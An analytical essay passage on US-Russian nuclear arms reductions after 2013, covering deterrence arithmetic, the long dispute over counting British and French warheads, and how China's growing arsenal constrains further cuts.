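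The commission wanted a force that could retaliate but could not disarm Russia. Six submarines carrying 270 warheads would be at sea at any time. Russian sources had told the commission that a "decapitating" first strike on Russia would take 300 warheads on alert. The commission therefore thought Moscow could worry less about American interceptors, because they would face a larger Russian retaliation. But it also recommended keeping interceptors on constant alert and developing a missile for prompt global strike, and Russian officials objected to both.

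### Objections to low numbers

Keith Payne, president of the National Institute for Public Policy and a former Pentagon official, criticised the plan at a Senate hearing in July 2012. He estimated that a first strike would leave only 135 to 180 American warheads, all on submarines at sea, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Gen. Cartwright* (2012). That is three or four submarines with 45 warheads each, but the commission planned to keep six at sea. Cartwright answered that even 200 or 300 warheads would be a catastrophe for any country. They mainly disagreed about how much retaliation is enough to deter an attack.

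Payne also objected that a force without silos would give an enemy too few targets. General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force chief of staff, similarly said that land-based missiles mean an adversary "has to strike the homeland". Silos do use up an attacker's warheads. The United States had about 450 silo missiles in 2013, so Russia would have needed 900 warheads to send two to each. That would have left it 650 under a limit of 1,550, but only 100 under a limit of 1,000. This is a good argument against scrapping the silos, but it also favours a lower limit for both countries.

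In *Minimum Deterrence* (2013), Payne and a group of former officials and officers collected a broader set of objections. Leaders reason differently, so nobody can promise that a small arsenal will deter all of them. Some may value their own survival and instruments of power more than their cities, and may protect what they value so well that destroying it would take many warheads. The United States might also have to deter several countries at once. Threatening civilian targets, as many supporters of low numbers recommend, raises legal and moral problems.

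Payne is right that nobody can know whether 300 warheads would deter every future leader, but the same is true of 1,550, and a leader who misjudges the danger may ignore both. His argument supports keeping several kinds of weapon more than it supports any particular total. In choosing a number, he relied partly on General Kevin Chilton, who told the Senate in 2010 that 1,550 was the lowest limit he could endorse. Chilton was then in charge of carrying out a war plan based on counterforce. He had defended the alert status of American forces as appropriate "given our strategy and guidance and policy", and the number he needed may also have depended on that guidance.

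Small forces also depend on submarines staying hidden. Payne questioned the assumption that they would remain undetected for 30 to 50 years. If Russia learned to track American submarines, the Global Zero force would lose every warhead expected to survive a surprise attack. Global Zero's later plan, described in its *NEW REPORT* responding to President Trump's nuclear policy, concentrated the risk further. It called for 650 deployed warheads and only five submarines, with 40 bombers in reserve. A force of 1,550 would also be weakened if submarines could be tracked, but it would still have silo-based missiles and bombers.

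### Would allies still trust American protection?

The United States has promised to defend its NATO allies, Japan and South Korea, with nuclear weapons if necessary. This promise, called extended deterrence, is harder to make believable than a threat to retaliate for an attack on one's own cities, because a president who launched nuclear weapons to save an ally would be inviting an attack on the United States. Being able to destroy many of the enemy's weapons first would reduce the damage and might make the promise more convincing. In a 2002 document that Kristensen quotes, Strategic Command argued similarly that every enemy weapon destroyed before use is one less to intercept or absorb.

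The paper by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments also argued that if American leaders could not name any situation short of an all-out attack on their country in which they would use nuclear weapons, allies and enemies would have little reason to believe their other threats. A president might therefore want options for limited strikes as well as a large retaliation, but those options would not take hundreds of extra warheads.

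Forsyth, Saltzman and Schaub largely accepted that a small arsenal would weaken these promises, and doubted that the promises were worth keeping. They wrote that alliances can draw more countries into a war and that France had built its own weapons despite American guarantees. They also noted that British and French weapons would still help reassure Europe. This answer would not satisfy allies without nuclear weapons, such as Poland or Japan, which might decide to build their own.

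But allies had much less reason to worry about a cut from 1,550 to 1,000 warheads. American forces could not have disarmed Russia at either level, so a president would have faced nearly the same danger in defending an ally. Allies might still have seen the cut as a sign of weakening commitment, especially if Russia had not matched it.

### The Pentagon's 2012 finding

In May 2012 the Pentagon sent Congress a report on Russian nuclear forces, prepared with the Director of National Intelligence. It concluded that Russia could not gain "a militarily significant advantage" by any plausible expansion of its strategic forces, even if it cheated on New START or broke out of it. The Federation of American Scientists obtained a heavily redacted copy through a freedom of information request and published the conclusion in *DOD*.

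The Pentagon defined strategic stability as each country's ability to cause unacceptable damage even after a disarming first strike. A Russian force would undermine that stability only if it could take this ability away from the United States. A larger Russian force could not take it away, mainly because some American submarines are always at sea.

The Senate had taken a different view when it approved New START, telling the president to manage reductions so that Russia's forces did not exceed American ones by enough to endanger national security. By the Pentagon's reasoning, a moderate Russian lead posed no such danger, but it could still have made a treaty harder to defend in Congress.

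The Pentagon's finding covered the force that the United States planned to keep under New START, so it did not directly show that 1,000 warheads would be enough. It also covered only the American side. Russia kept more of its warheads on land, where an American attack could reach them, and faced American defences that no treaty limited.

### How many warheads would get through?

A simple calculation shows how the size of a force, its chance of surviving and the enemy's defences work together:

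arriving warheads = (deployed warheads × share surviving a first strike) − (interceptors × chance that each succeeds)

If the result is negative, no warheads arrive. All of the inputs below are illustrative and are not estimates of real forces.

Suppose a country has 1,550 deployed warheads and a surprise attack destroys 80 percent of them. It has 310 left and fires them all. Its enemy has 44 interceptors, as many as the United States planned to have in Alaska and California, and each has a 50 percent chance of destroying a warhead. They stop 22 warheads, and 288 arrive. The table repeats the calculation for smaller forces and for 400 interceptors, which would stop 200 warheads.

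| Deployed warheads | Surviving (20%) | Arriving against 44 interceptors | Arriving against 400 interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,550 | 310 | 288 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 178 | 0 |
| 300 | 60 | 38 | 0 |

A given number of interceptors stops the same number of warheads whatever the size of the force, so interceptors matter more as forces shrink. The 44 interceptors stop 7 percent of the surviving warheads from the largest force and 37 percent of those from the smallest. With 400 interceptors, the defence could stop just enough warheads to leave the country with 1,000 none of its survivors.

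The share of warheads that would survive a first strike matters at least as much as the total number. A country can raise that share by sending more submarines to sea and moving more missile trucks out of their garages. The next table shows what happens to a force of 1,000 warheads as the share changes. It also gives the smallest force that could deliver 100 warheads, the number Bundy called unthinkable.

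| Share surviving | 1,000 warheads: arriving against 44 interceptors | 1,000 warheads: arriving against 400 interceptors | Force needed to deliver 100 against 44 | Force needed to deliver 100 against 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78 | 0 | 1,220 | 3,000 |
| 20% | 178 | 0 | 610 | 1,500 |
| 50% | 478 | 300 | 244 | 600 |

A country that cut its force from 1,550 warheads to 1,000 could retaliate just as strongly if it raised the share that would survive an attack from 20 percent to 31 percent. Either force would have 310 surviving warheads, so this holds however many interceptors the rival has.

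The calculation favours the defence by assuming that every interceptor can reach a warhead and by using a success rate about twice Pukhov's estimate. It also keeps the surviving share fixed when both countries cut. An attacker with fewer warheads would usually destroy a smaller share of the other country's arsenal, unless that country had made its cuts by closing silos, which leaves fewer targets. Conventional missiles that could destroy silos would lower the surviving share, because an attacker could save its nuclear warheads for other targets.

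### Hidden and stored warheads

Cheating also matters more as the limits fall. A hundred hidden warheads are about 6 percent of a limit of 1,550, 10 percent of 1,000 and a third of 300.

Suppose a country with 1,550 warheads attacks an enemy's 450 silos with two warheads each. It uses 900 and has 650 left. If it had also hidden 100 warheads, it would have 750 left, 15 percent more. Now suppose both countries have cut to 300 warheads and the enemy has only 100 silos. The attacker uses 200 warheads and has 100 left, but with the hidden warheads it has 200, twice as many. It could use the remaining warheads to threaten the enemy's cities or to deter other countries.

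The extra warheads would still not help the attacker find submarines, so an enemy with 100 or more warheads at sea could retaliate as before. The Pentagon's reasoning about cheating also holds at lower numbers, as long as enough submarines stay hidden. Hidden interceptors would be more dangerous. In the first table, the force of 300 delivers 38 warheads against 44 interceptors. Another 100 interceptors with the same success rate would stop all 38.

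Warheads that a treaty allows a country to store could matter more than cheating. Obama's proposal would probably have moved about 500 American warheads into storage, five times as many as the 100 hidden warheads in the example. The Global Zero commission proposed limiting the total to 900, with only 450 in storage. Such a limit would have depended on inspections of warhead depots.

### Was 1,000 near a floor?

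The United States needed well under 1,000 warheads to retaliate. Suppose it had 1,000, with 70 percent on submarines, as in the missile force of 2026, and half of the submarines at sea. The 350 warheads at sea would survive even if Russia destroyed everything else. If Russia's 68 interceptors around Moscow worked half the time, they would stop 34 warheads and 316 would arrive. The United States needed more warheads if it also wanted to keep counterforce, the ability to strike Russia's nuclear forces. The Obama administration concluded in its review that a one-third cut would leave enough for counterforce too, but it did not endorse a deeper cut.

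Russia was not near the minimum number of warheads it needed in 2013 either, if its forces only had to retaliate against the defences that existed then. If 20 percent of 1,000 warheads had survived an attack, Russia could have delivered 178 against the 44 planned interceptors, and if 10 percent had survived, it could have delivered 78.

Russia had a stronger case for keeping New START's limit of 1,550 warheads if it was planning for the following decades. If an attack destroyed 80 percent of its warheads and 400 American interceptors then worked half the time, Russia would have needed 1,500 warheads to deliver 100, so the limit would have been just enough. But American defences would have had to grow ninefold and achieve that success rate against real warheads and decoys. Russia could also have kept more submarines at sea, or put stored warheads back on its missiles as the interceptors appeared.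 A cautious planner could still have preferred to keep 1,550, but this calculation does not show that Russia needed that many.

American opinion has also moved towards larger arsenals since 2013. In a Heritage Foundation paper, *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal of 2050*, Peters (2025) recommended about 4,625 deployed weapons by 2050, three times New START's limit, in response to growing arsenals in China, Russia and North Korea. A model of two rivals leaves out the need to deter several countries, which gives the United States a reason to keep more warheads.

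Supporters of cuts also thought other countries' arsenals limited how far Russia would go. Two Brookings analysts proposed that the next treaty leave the United States and Russia with 2,000 to 2,500 warheads each, counting those in storage. One of them wrote in Brookings' *Senator Hagel and Nuclear Weapons* that the Global Zero total of 900 might be too low for that step, largely because the two doubted that Moscow would go below 2,000 unless other nuclear-armed countries joined.

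## Should British and French warheads count?

Britain and France are the only NATO members besides the United States with their own nuclear weapons, and New START did not limit those weapons. When Russian officials said in 2013 that other countries must join further cuts, they partly revived an old demand. Moscow had first asked in 1972 for British and French forces to count, and Washington had always refused.

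### Nine submarines in SALT I

SALT I froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side. It allowed the Soviet Union up to 62 modern missile submarines with 950 launchers, and the United States up to 44 with 710. Nine days before the signing, the Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said this lead only partly made up for American advantages, including the submarines of NATO allies.

Semenov's statement, printed with the agreement in NTI's *SALT I*, accepted that the United States and its allies could together have 50 submarines with 800 launchers. The United States already had 41 submarines with 656 launchers, which left nine submarines and 144 launchers for Britain and France. If the allies went beyond the submarines they had or were building, Semenov said, the Soviet Union could add the same number. The American negotiator, Gerard Smith, replied that the United States did not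 accept this reasoning. Both men repeated their positions on the day of the signing, so the two governments accepted the same limits while disagreeing about what the limits were for. Their 1974 outline for the next treaty left out other countries' forces.

### The Soviet count of 162 missiles

The demand to count British and French warheads became a central dispute in the talks on intermediate-range missiles, which began in 1981. Since 1977 the Soviet Union had been deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of 5,000 km. In response, NATO planned to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe. NATO had also decided that no agreement should give Moscow "compensation" for British and French weapons, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988).

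Moscow first proposed that it and NATO each keep 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft in and around Europe, with British and French weapons counted in NATO's 300. Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker* reported that the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered in December 1982 to cut the SS-20s aimed at Western Europe from 250 to about 162, equal to the number of British and French missiles. In October 1983 he offered to keep about 140 launchers with 420 warheads, equal to the Soviet estimate of British and French warheads. Each proposal would have barred the United States from stationing new missiles in Europe.

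Comparing launchers favoured Moscow, because 162 SS-20s could carry 486 warheads. *Soviet-American and Soviet-Chinese Relations under Y.V. Andropov* concluded that Andropov meant to keep the Soviet advantage. *Time* objected that the Soviet tally treated France's land-based missiles as equal to SS-20s, which had almost twice the range. The October 1983 offer partly met this criticism by comparing warheads instead of launchers.

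American officials thought the demand was a tactic. According to a strategy paper in the Reagan Library, Moscow would keep calling the SS-20 comparable to French and British systems, but its real aim was to stop the American deployment altogether. Soviet conduct supported this view. In November 1983, shortly before the first American missiles arrived, the Soviet negotiator Yuli Kvitsinsky told his American counterpart, Paul Nitze, that Moscow would temporarily set aside the British and French forces. In return, he wanted Washington to propose giving up all 572 of its missiles in exchange for an equal Soviet cut, according to Time's *A Soviet Walkout*. Nitze doubted that his government would present a Soviet idea as its own, and the Soviet delegation left the talks on 23 November.

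The talks resumed in 1985. Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* reported that the first stage of a proposal by Mikhail Gorbachev would again have reduced the SS-20 force to the combined French and British total. But the treaty he and Ronald Reagan signed in December 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km and did not compensate Moscow for British or French weapons. The Soviet Union gave up the missiles it had said it needed to balance those weapons, and the United States withdrew its missiles from Europe.

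START I, the Moscow Treaty and New START did not count British or French warheads. New START barred the United States and Russia from transferring strategic weapons to others, but it exempted existing arrangements. Russia therefore accepted in 2010 that the United States would keep supplying missiles to Britain.

### Russia's argument at lower numbers

British submarines carry American Trident missiles, which Britain leases from a shared stock and fits with its own warheads. In 2013 OSW summarised the Russian view that these submarines were so closely connected to American forces in supply and operations that US-Russian limits should take them into account.

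Moscow also argued that allied warheads matter more as Russia's own numbers fall. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that France had about 300 warheads and Britain 250, according to a July 2013 Brookings op-ed.

| | Warheads, 2013 (estimates) | As a share of 1,550 | As a share of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 300 | 19% | 30% |
| Britain | 250 | 16% | 25% |
| Both | 550 | 35% | 55% |

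Under New START's limits, the United States, Britain and France together could have had 2,100 warheads against Russia's 1,550. If the United States and Russia had both cut to 1,000, the Western total would have been 1,550 against Russia's 1,000. To match all three countries, Russia would have had to stay at the New START limit of 1,550 while only the United States made cuts.

These percentages overstate the allies' weight, because they compare entire British and French stockpiles with only the deployed strategic part of Russia's. Russia's military stockpile held about 4,500 warheads, so the allies' 550 equaled about 12 percent of it. Even with 1,000 deployed warheads, Russia would have had more than three times France's total and four times Britain's.

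The allied warheads would also have added little to a first strike, because Russia's submarines at sea would still have survived it.

British and French warheads gave Russia more countries to deter. Suppose Russia had 1,000 warheads and 200 survived an attack. It would have to fire 122 at the United States for 100 to get past 44 interceptors that each work half the time. That would leave 78 for Britain and France, which had no defences against long-range missiles. If only 100 survived, Russia could not get 100 through to the United States even by firing all of them, and it would have none left for Britain and France. Russia therefore had some reason for concern at 1,000 warheads if it expected to lose nine-tenths of them, and much more reason at 300 or 400.

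### Independent command and small arsenals

Britain and France reply that they alone decide when to use their weapons. Both insisted on this in the 1980s, according to CVCE, a research centre on European integration. *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* (2026), an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, explains that France shares neither its nuclear planning nor the decision to fire. The British prime minister can also order a launch without American permission, but Britain could not maintain its missiles for long without American help. Russia therefore has a better case for counting British weapons with American ones than for counting French weapons.

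Russian planners have to consider every warhead that could hit their country, whoever gives the order. But because Britain and France command their own forces, Washington cannot offer British or French cuts in a negotiation. The United States could only compensate Russia by giving it a higher limit, for example 1,550 Russian warheads against 1,000 American ones. The Senate had already warned against a large Russian lead, so such a treaty would have had little chance of approval.

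Britain and France also argue that they have small forces and have already reduced them without a treaty. France cut its stockpile from more than 540 warheads to about 290 after 1992. It also dismantled its land-based missiles and closed the plants that made material for warheads. France bases its warhead numbers on what would cause an enemy "unacceptable damage", not on the size of other arsenals. A Russian cut from 1,550 deployed warheads to 1,000 would therefore not lower the French requirement, although weaker Russian missile defences might. Proportional cuts would also affect the countries very differently. A one-third cut would have left Russia with 1,033 deployed warheads and France with 200 in all.

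### How seriously did Moscow mean it in 2013?

Russia had raised the issue of the British and French arsenals for four decades, and OSW thought it did not want to fall to a level comparable with other nuclear powers. It might have cared more in 2013 than before because a lower limit would have made France's stockpile relatively larger. Before its post-Cold War cuts, France's stockpile equalled about 9 percent of START I's limit of 6,000 warheads, whereas its 2013 stockpile would have equalled about 30 percent of a limit of 1,000.

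Even so, the issue of British and French warheads was mainly a convenient reason for Russia to refuse Obama's offer. Russia had accepted a treaty that excluded them three years earlier, and neither Britain nor France had increased its arsenal since. In June 2013 Lavrov also said that the talks should include every country with nuclear weapons, not only the officially recognised powers, according to *Lavrov* (2013), a PanARMENIAN.Net report. That would have brought in India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not admit to having nuclear weapons.

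In 1972 Semenov accepted the existing allied forces and claimed a right to add Soviet submarines if those forces grew. Moscow could also have protected itself more simply by attaching a similar statement to a treaty with a limit of 1,000 warheads, and could have withdrawn if Britain or France built up. The Brookings analysts wanted countries with medium-sized arsenals to promise not to expand. That promise would also have dealt with most of the military problem without requiring Britain or France to cut.

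### British and French increases since 2021

Britain and France have since given Russia a stronger argument. In 2010 Britain planned to reduce its stockpile to 180 warheads by the mid-2020s. In 2021 it instead raised its ceiling to 260 and stopped publishing the number of warheads in service. In June 2025 it said it would buy American F-35A aircraft and join the NATO mission in which allied pilots would drop American nuclear bombs.

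Russia's ambassador in London, Andrei Kelin, said in February 2026 that Britain planned to add about 60 warheads in the coming years (RIA Novosti, *Российский посол высказался о возможных переговоров со Европой по ЯО*, 2026). Britain's ceiling is 80 warheads above its old target, but the government no longer publishes the size of its stockpile, so outsiders cannot tell how many it has added.

President Emmanuel Macron announced on 2 March 2026 that France would increase its number of nuclear warheads for the first time since 1992. He gave no number, ended France's practice of disclosing the size of its arsenal and dropped the limit of 300 warheads that his predecessors had observed. CSIS attributes the increase mainly to better missile defences among France's possible enemies, and partly to a wish to reassure European allies. France and Britain had declared in July 2025 that any extreme threat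 to Europe would prompt a response from both.

Under Macron's new policy of "forward deterrence", allies can take part in French nuclear exercises, and France can temporarily send aircraft from its strategic forces to seven countries, including Germany and Poland, according to OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026). France does not plan to store nuclear weapons there. But aircraft based in Poland would be much closer to Russia, which makes it harder to argue that French weapons protect only France.

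Even with these changes, the total may not have grown much yet. If Britain had filled its ceiling of 260 warheads and France still had 290, they would have 550 together, the same as the 2013 estimate. Alexei Meshkov, a Russian senator and former ambassador to France, claimed in December 2026 that the two arsenals had grown while Russia and the United States cut theirs, but the French figures show no growth before 2026.

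### The demand since 2023

Putin made the demand much more prominent on 21 February 2023, when he suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said that before discussing a return, Russia had to understand how to account for the British and French arsenals as part of NATO's "combined striking capability" (Interfax, *Before revisiting New START problems, Russia should understand how strategic arsenals*). He added that these weapons "are also aimed against us" (The Anglo-Celt, *Putin suspends Russia's participation in remaining major nuclear treaty with US*). General Evgeny Buzhinsky, who chaired the executive board of PIR Center, a Moscow research institute, took this as a condition for Russia's return (*Comment by Gen. Evgeny P. Buzhinsky*, 2023). New START had never covered British and French weapons, so the United States could not have met the condition by complying with the treaty.

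When Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to the old limits for another year, Russia did not repeat its demand that British and French warheads count. Russian officials raised the issue again in early 2026, when they discussed a new treaty. Ryabkov called the two countries America's closest allies and said that ignoring their arsenals would be irresponsible, according to Gazeta.ru's *В МИД России высказались о договоре, который придет на смену ДСНВ* (2026). This difference fits the argument that allied warheads matter more as limits fall, but it also suggests that Moscow can drop the demand when it wants an agreement.

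Neither Britain nor France has permanently ruled out joining talks. Margaret Beckett, then British foreign secretary, said in 2007 that Britain would willingly include its weapons in negotiations once that became useful. In 1983 the French president, François Mitterrand, first wanted large superpower cuts, a better balance of conventional forces in Europe and an end to the race in missile defences. Russia's conditions in 2013 included the last two. Macron said in 2026 that future talks might cover nuclear forces "on an equitable basis", but did not explain whether he meant a European negotiation or one that included the United States and China.

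Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's representative to international organisations in Vienna, said in January 2026 that France would consider taking part in talks only if Russia and the United States reduced their arsenals. He called this a veiled form of categorical refusal (Lenta.ru, *Раскрыты условия для будущего ДСНВ*, 2026). But Russia will not make further cuts until France joins the talks, so each country is waiting for the other to act first.

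On 19 November 2026, Putin, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to begin talks on reducing nuclear risks, without Britain or France. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Two weeks later, Meshkov said that the demand still stood and that any future reductions should take account of the total Western arsenal, according to Aleshin's *В Совете Федерации указали на рост ядерных арсеналов Франции и Британии* (2026). To calculate that total, negotiators would need stockpile figures that Britain and France now keep secret.

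## How did China's growing arsenal limit American and Russian cuts?

Russia's 2013 condition that other nuclear-armed countries join further cuts applied to China as well as to Britain and France. China held the same kinds of weapons as the United States and Russia, but their treaties did not limit it. It had about 250 warheads when Obama spoke in Berlin, so any worry about China then was mostly about what it might build later. By January 2026 it had about 620, and the United States wanted any treaty replacing New START to include China.

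### From 250 warheads to 620

China does not publish the size of its arsenal, so every figure is an outside estimate. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026), which draws on Chinese-language sources, estimates that China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. If the estimate of 250 for 2013 is right, China added about seven warheads a year between 2013 and 2019. The Pentagon's figure for 2020 was just over 200, so American comparisons that start from that figure show faster growth than Zhang's figures do.

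In the summer of 2021 American researchers studying commercial satellite images found that China was building three large fields of missile silos in its northern deserts. The latest count is 120 silos near Hami, 110 near Yumen and 90 near Yulin, or 320 in all. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put the total at about 350, including new silos in three mountainous areas (Breaking Defense, 2025).

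Later in 2021 the Pentagon forecast that China could have 700 warheads within six years and 1,000 by 2030, a faster build-up than it had expected, according to Gazeta's *China expande arsenal nuclear de forma acelerada, alertam EUA*. The most recent estimates are similar. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, gives about 620 warheads for January 2026. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gave the same total in July, but it is not an independent check because Kristensen and Korda worked on both. The Pentagon's December 2025 report put the stockpile in the "low 600s" through 2024 and still expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, Breaking Defense (2025) reported.

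China may not pass 1,000 warheads by the end of 2030, which would require adding about 76 a year. It had added about 100 a year since 2020, but the Pentagon now saw a slower rate and did not explain why, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). SIPRI's estimate rose by only 20 during 2025. In *Chinese nuclear weapons 2024*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2024) thought the Pentagon's longer projection, to 2035, extended the growth rate of 2019 to 2021. They called the projection feasible but uncertain. Other analysts think the official figures are too low, including Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official, in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*.

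Few of China's nuclear weapons are ready to fire. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had at most 34 warheads on its missiles in January 2026, when Russia had deployed 1,796. China has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, but the Pentagon believes China has loaded only a little over 100 of its new silos.

### What could Russia and the United States know in 2013?

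China had not begun building the silo fields when Obama made his offer in 2013. Zhang writes that Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011 and decided the size of its new force during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. If he is right, China had not yet decided how much to build at the time of the offer.

Some people already suspected that China had a large hidden arsenal. In 2011 Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official who taught at Georgetown University, suggested that China's network of military tunnels might hold as many as 3,000 warheads. A year later Viktor Yesin, a retired Russian general, estimated in an article that China had 1,600 to 1,800. General Robert Kehler, then head of US Strategic Command, rejected such figures in 2012 and put the number at several hundred. Later estimates support Kehler's figure. Yesin did not speak for the Russian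 government, but his article shows that at least some Russian military experts worried about China before the Berlin speech.

Russian officials did not name China in public, but Ryabkov's May 2013 complaint about other countries' growing forces fitted China better than Britain or France, which were cutting their arsenals.

A cut to about 1,000 deployed warheads would still have left the United States and Russia well ahead of China, which had about 250 warheads in total. Even at 100 warheads a year, its fastest rate so far, China would have needed more than seven years to reach 1,000. The United States and Russia each had thousands more warheads in storage, and either could have deployed hundreds of them in much less time.

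China expanded its arsenal while New START allowed the United States 1,550 warheads, so a limit that high did not discourage it. Zhang's account of Chinese motives makes it unlikely that a ceiling of 1,000 would have encouraged more building by making equality look easier to reach, though he has to infer what the leaders thought from what they and their officers published.

### Why China built more

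Chinese leaders sized their first nuclear force to threaten Soviet cities, which they thought would take few weapons. In 1958 Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. Zhang writes that China stopped building weapons in the 1980s, once it could strike back at the Soviet Union, and also stopped making material for warheads. It could barely retaliate against the United States, which was then nearly an ally.

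China's small long-range arsenal became a problem when the United States became its main adversary. Forsyth and his co-authors estimated in 2010 that only about 30 Chinese warheads could reach the continental United States. If an American first strike had destroyed 80 percent of them, six would have survived. The 44 American interceptors planned in 2013 could have stopped 22 warheads if they worked half the time. China therefore had much more reason than Russia to fear even the limited American defences of that year.

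By 2026 China had about 400 warheads assigned to its land-based intercontinental missiles. On the same assumptions, 80 would survive and 58 would arrive, but none would get through against 400 interceptors. China, like Russia in the earlier example, would need 1,500 warheads to get 100 past those interceptors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says China may reach 1,500 warheads by 2035 if it keeps up its recent rate of growth. The match is a coincidence, since the example's inputs are invented, but the example illustrates why Zhang expects the final size of the Chinese force to depend heavily on American missile defences and counterforce weapons.

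Some American officials and analysts believe that China wants equality with the United States, or the ability to coerce its neighbours or fight a limited nuclear war. The new silos and early-warning system do not prove this, because both would also be useful to a country that only wanted to retaliate. China's medium-range DF-26 missiles are more consistent with preparing for a limited war. They can carry nuclear or conventional warheads to targets about 4,000 km away, and perhaps 100 of them have a nuclear role.

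### The two-peer problem

In October 2023 the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States, a bipartisan panel of twelve, concluded that the country would soon face two nuclear peers for the first time. It wanted American forces able to deter Russia and China at the same time, because the two might act together or one might take advantage of an American war with the other. It called the existing plan to replace old missiles, submarines and bombers necessary but not sufficient. It also urged the government to prepare to deploy stored warheads, but did not recommend a total.

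Numerical equality is not a workable goal for three large nuclear powers. Earlier treaties gave Russia and the United States the same limit, so each could tell its public that it had not fallen behind. But three countries cannot each have as many warheads as the other two combined. With equal limits of 1,000, each country would face 2,000 warheads. The United States and Russia could each match their two rivals combined only if China had none.

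Critics dispute that China is a nuclear peer of the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Nuclear Weapons, 2025* (2025) stated flatly that it is not. China has 620 warheads, compared with 3,700 in the American military stockpile, and even 1,000 would be little more than a quarter of the American number. Zhang thinks China cannot reach parity. These comparisons answer the claim that China is about to overtake the United States, but they do not determine how many warheads the United States should aim at China, which depends on what the warheads are for.

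### Two warheads for every silo

If the United States wanted to be able to destroy China's 320 new silos, it would need 640 warheads, since planners usually assign two to each silo. That is more than the 550 warheads that a cut from 1,550 to 1,000 would remove.

If the United States wants only to retaliate, it needs far fewer warheads. To land 100 on each country, it would need about 134 surviving warheads for Russia, allowing for Moscow's interceptors, and 100 for China if China had no comparable defence. The total of 234 is well below the 350 warheads that a force of 1,000 could have at sea. A joint attack by Russia and China would not make the submarines carrying them easier to find.

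| American aim in China | Warheads aimed at China | Left for everything else, from 1,550 | Left for everything else, from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | 100 | 1,450 | 900 |
| One warhead for each of 320 silos | 320 | 1,230 | 680 |
| Two for each of 320 silos | 640 | 910 | 360 |
| Two for each of 350 silos | 700 | 850 | 300 |

With 360 warheads left, the United States could send two to each of 180 Russian silos but would have none for bomber bases, submarine ports or command posts. A planner committed to counterforce against both countries would have good reason to reject a limit of 1,000 warheads.

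The 640 warheads would probably achieve little. China has probably made only about 150 warheads for the missiles in its new silos, so the United States would use more than four for each one it destroyed. China would also keep up to 190 warheads on mobile intercontinental missiles and about 70 on submarines, unless the United States struck them in their garages and ports. Destroying the silos would reduce the damage from a Chinese attack, which is the usual argument for counterforce, but would fall far short of preventing one. China could also launch its silo missiles on warning, before the American warheads arrived.

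Chinese silos would thus force the United States to use up warheads in an attack, as American silos were meant to do to Russia. China can add a silo more cheaply than the United States can add two warheads and the missiles to carry them. If Washington keeps counterforce as its goal, it will need more warheads for each new Chinese silo, and no fixed limit with Russia will look safe for long.

### What Russia says about China

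Russia publicly sides with China. Their joint statement of May 2025 accused some nuclear powers of trying, with their allies' help, to weaken other countries' deterrents and gain complete military dominance, according to Daily Pakistan's *China, Russia call for end to cold war mentality among nuclear powers*. Xi and Putin condemned American nuclear policy again at a summit a year later, Gulf Today (2026) reported.

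Russia has also supplied fuel for a Chinese reactor that American officials fear could make plutonium for warheads. This suggests that Russia does not expect to face those warheads, but it was short of partners after invading Ukraine and may have accepted a long-term risk for a quick gain.

Chinese missiles can reach Russia more easily than they can reach the United States. The two countries fought over their border in 1969, and Zhang writes that China built one of its early missiles partly to hit Moscow. The Pentagon thinks "mutual distrust" still limits their cooperation, according to The Edge Singapore. Russia may therefore want more warheads than it would need against the United States and its allies alone, but not want to say so.

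For now, China's build-up probably helps Russia more than it threatens it. An American warhead aimed at a Chinese silo cannot also be aimed at Russia. The build-up also gives Moscow a reason not to cut its own arsenal, which it can use without quarreling with Beijing.

### Why China refuses to negotiate

China's main argument against joining talks is that its arsenal is much smaller. In February 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said that China would not join "at this stage" because its forces were not on the same scale as the American and Russian ones. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) puts China's arsenal at about 620 warheads and the other two at more than 5,000 each, counting retired warheads. An equal limit above 620 would let China build more warheads, while a limit of 620 would require the United States and Russia to scrap most of theirs.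 Limits that kept the present ratio would commit China by treaty to a smaller arsenal.

This argument will weaken if the forecasts are right. The American stockpile is now six times the size of China's, but would be less than four times its size if China reached 1,000 warheads. Beijing has never named a ratio at which it would take part.

Secrecy protects a small nuclear force more than a large one. Suppose that 100 of China's 320 silos hold missiles. An attacker who does not know which ones must target all 320, which takes 640 warheads at two per silo. If China declared the loaded silos, as New START required of its parties, the attacker would need only 200. Inspections of storage sites would carry a similar risk, because China keeps most of its warheads in a central complex and a few regional depots.

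The same secrecy encourages other countries to plan as if all 320 silos were loaded. An agreement could reduce the problem by having China declare only its total number of missiles and let inspectors open a few silos at random. China could then move the missiles around. However, China would still have to let foreign inspectors onto its bases for the first time.

China also relies on its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control repeated the promise and said that China keeps its forces at the minimum level its security requires. If the promise holds, Chinese weapons threaten only a country that has already attacked with nuclear weapons, and Beijing can argue that those who reserve the right to strike first should disarm first. Other governments cannot verify the promise, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that some experts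 doubt it. Launch on warning would make the promise less reliable, since a false alarm could lead China to fire first by mistake.

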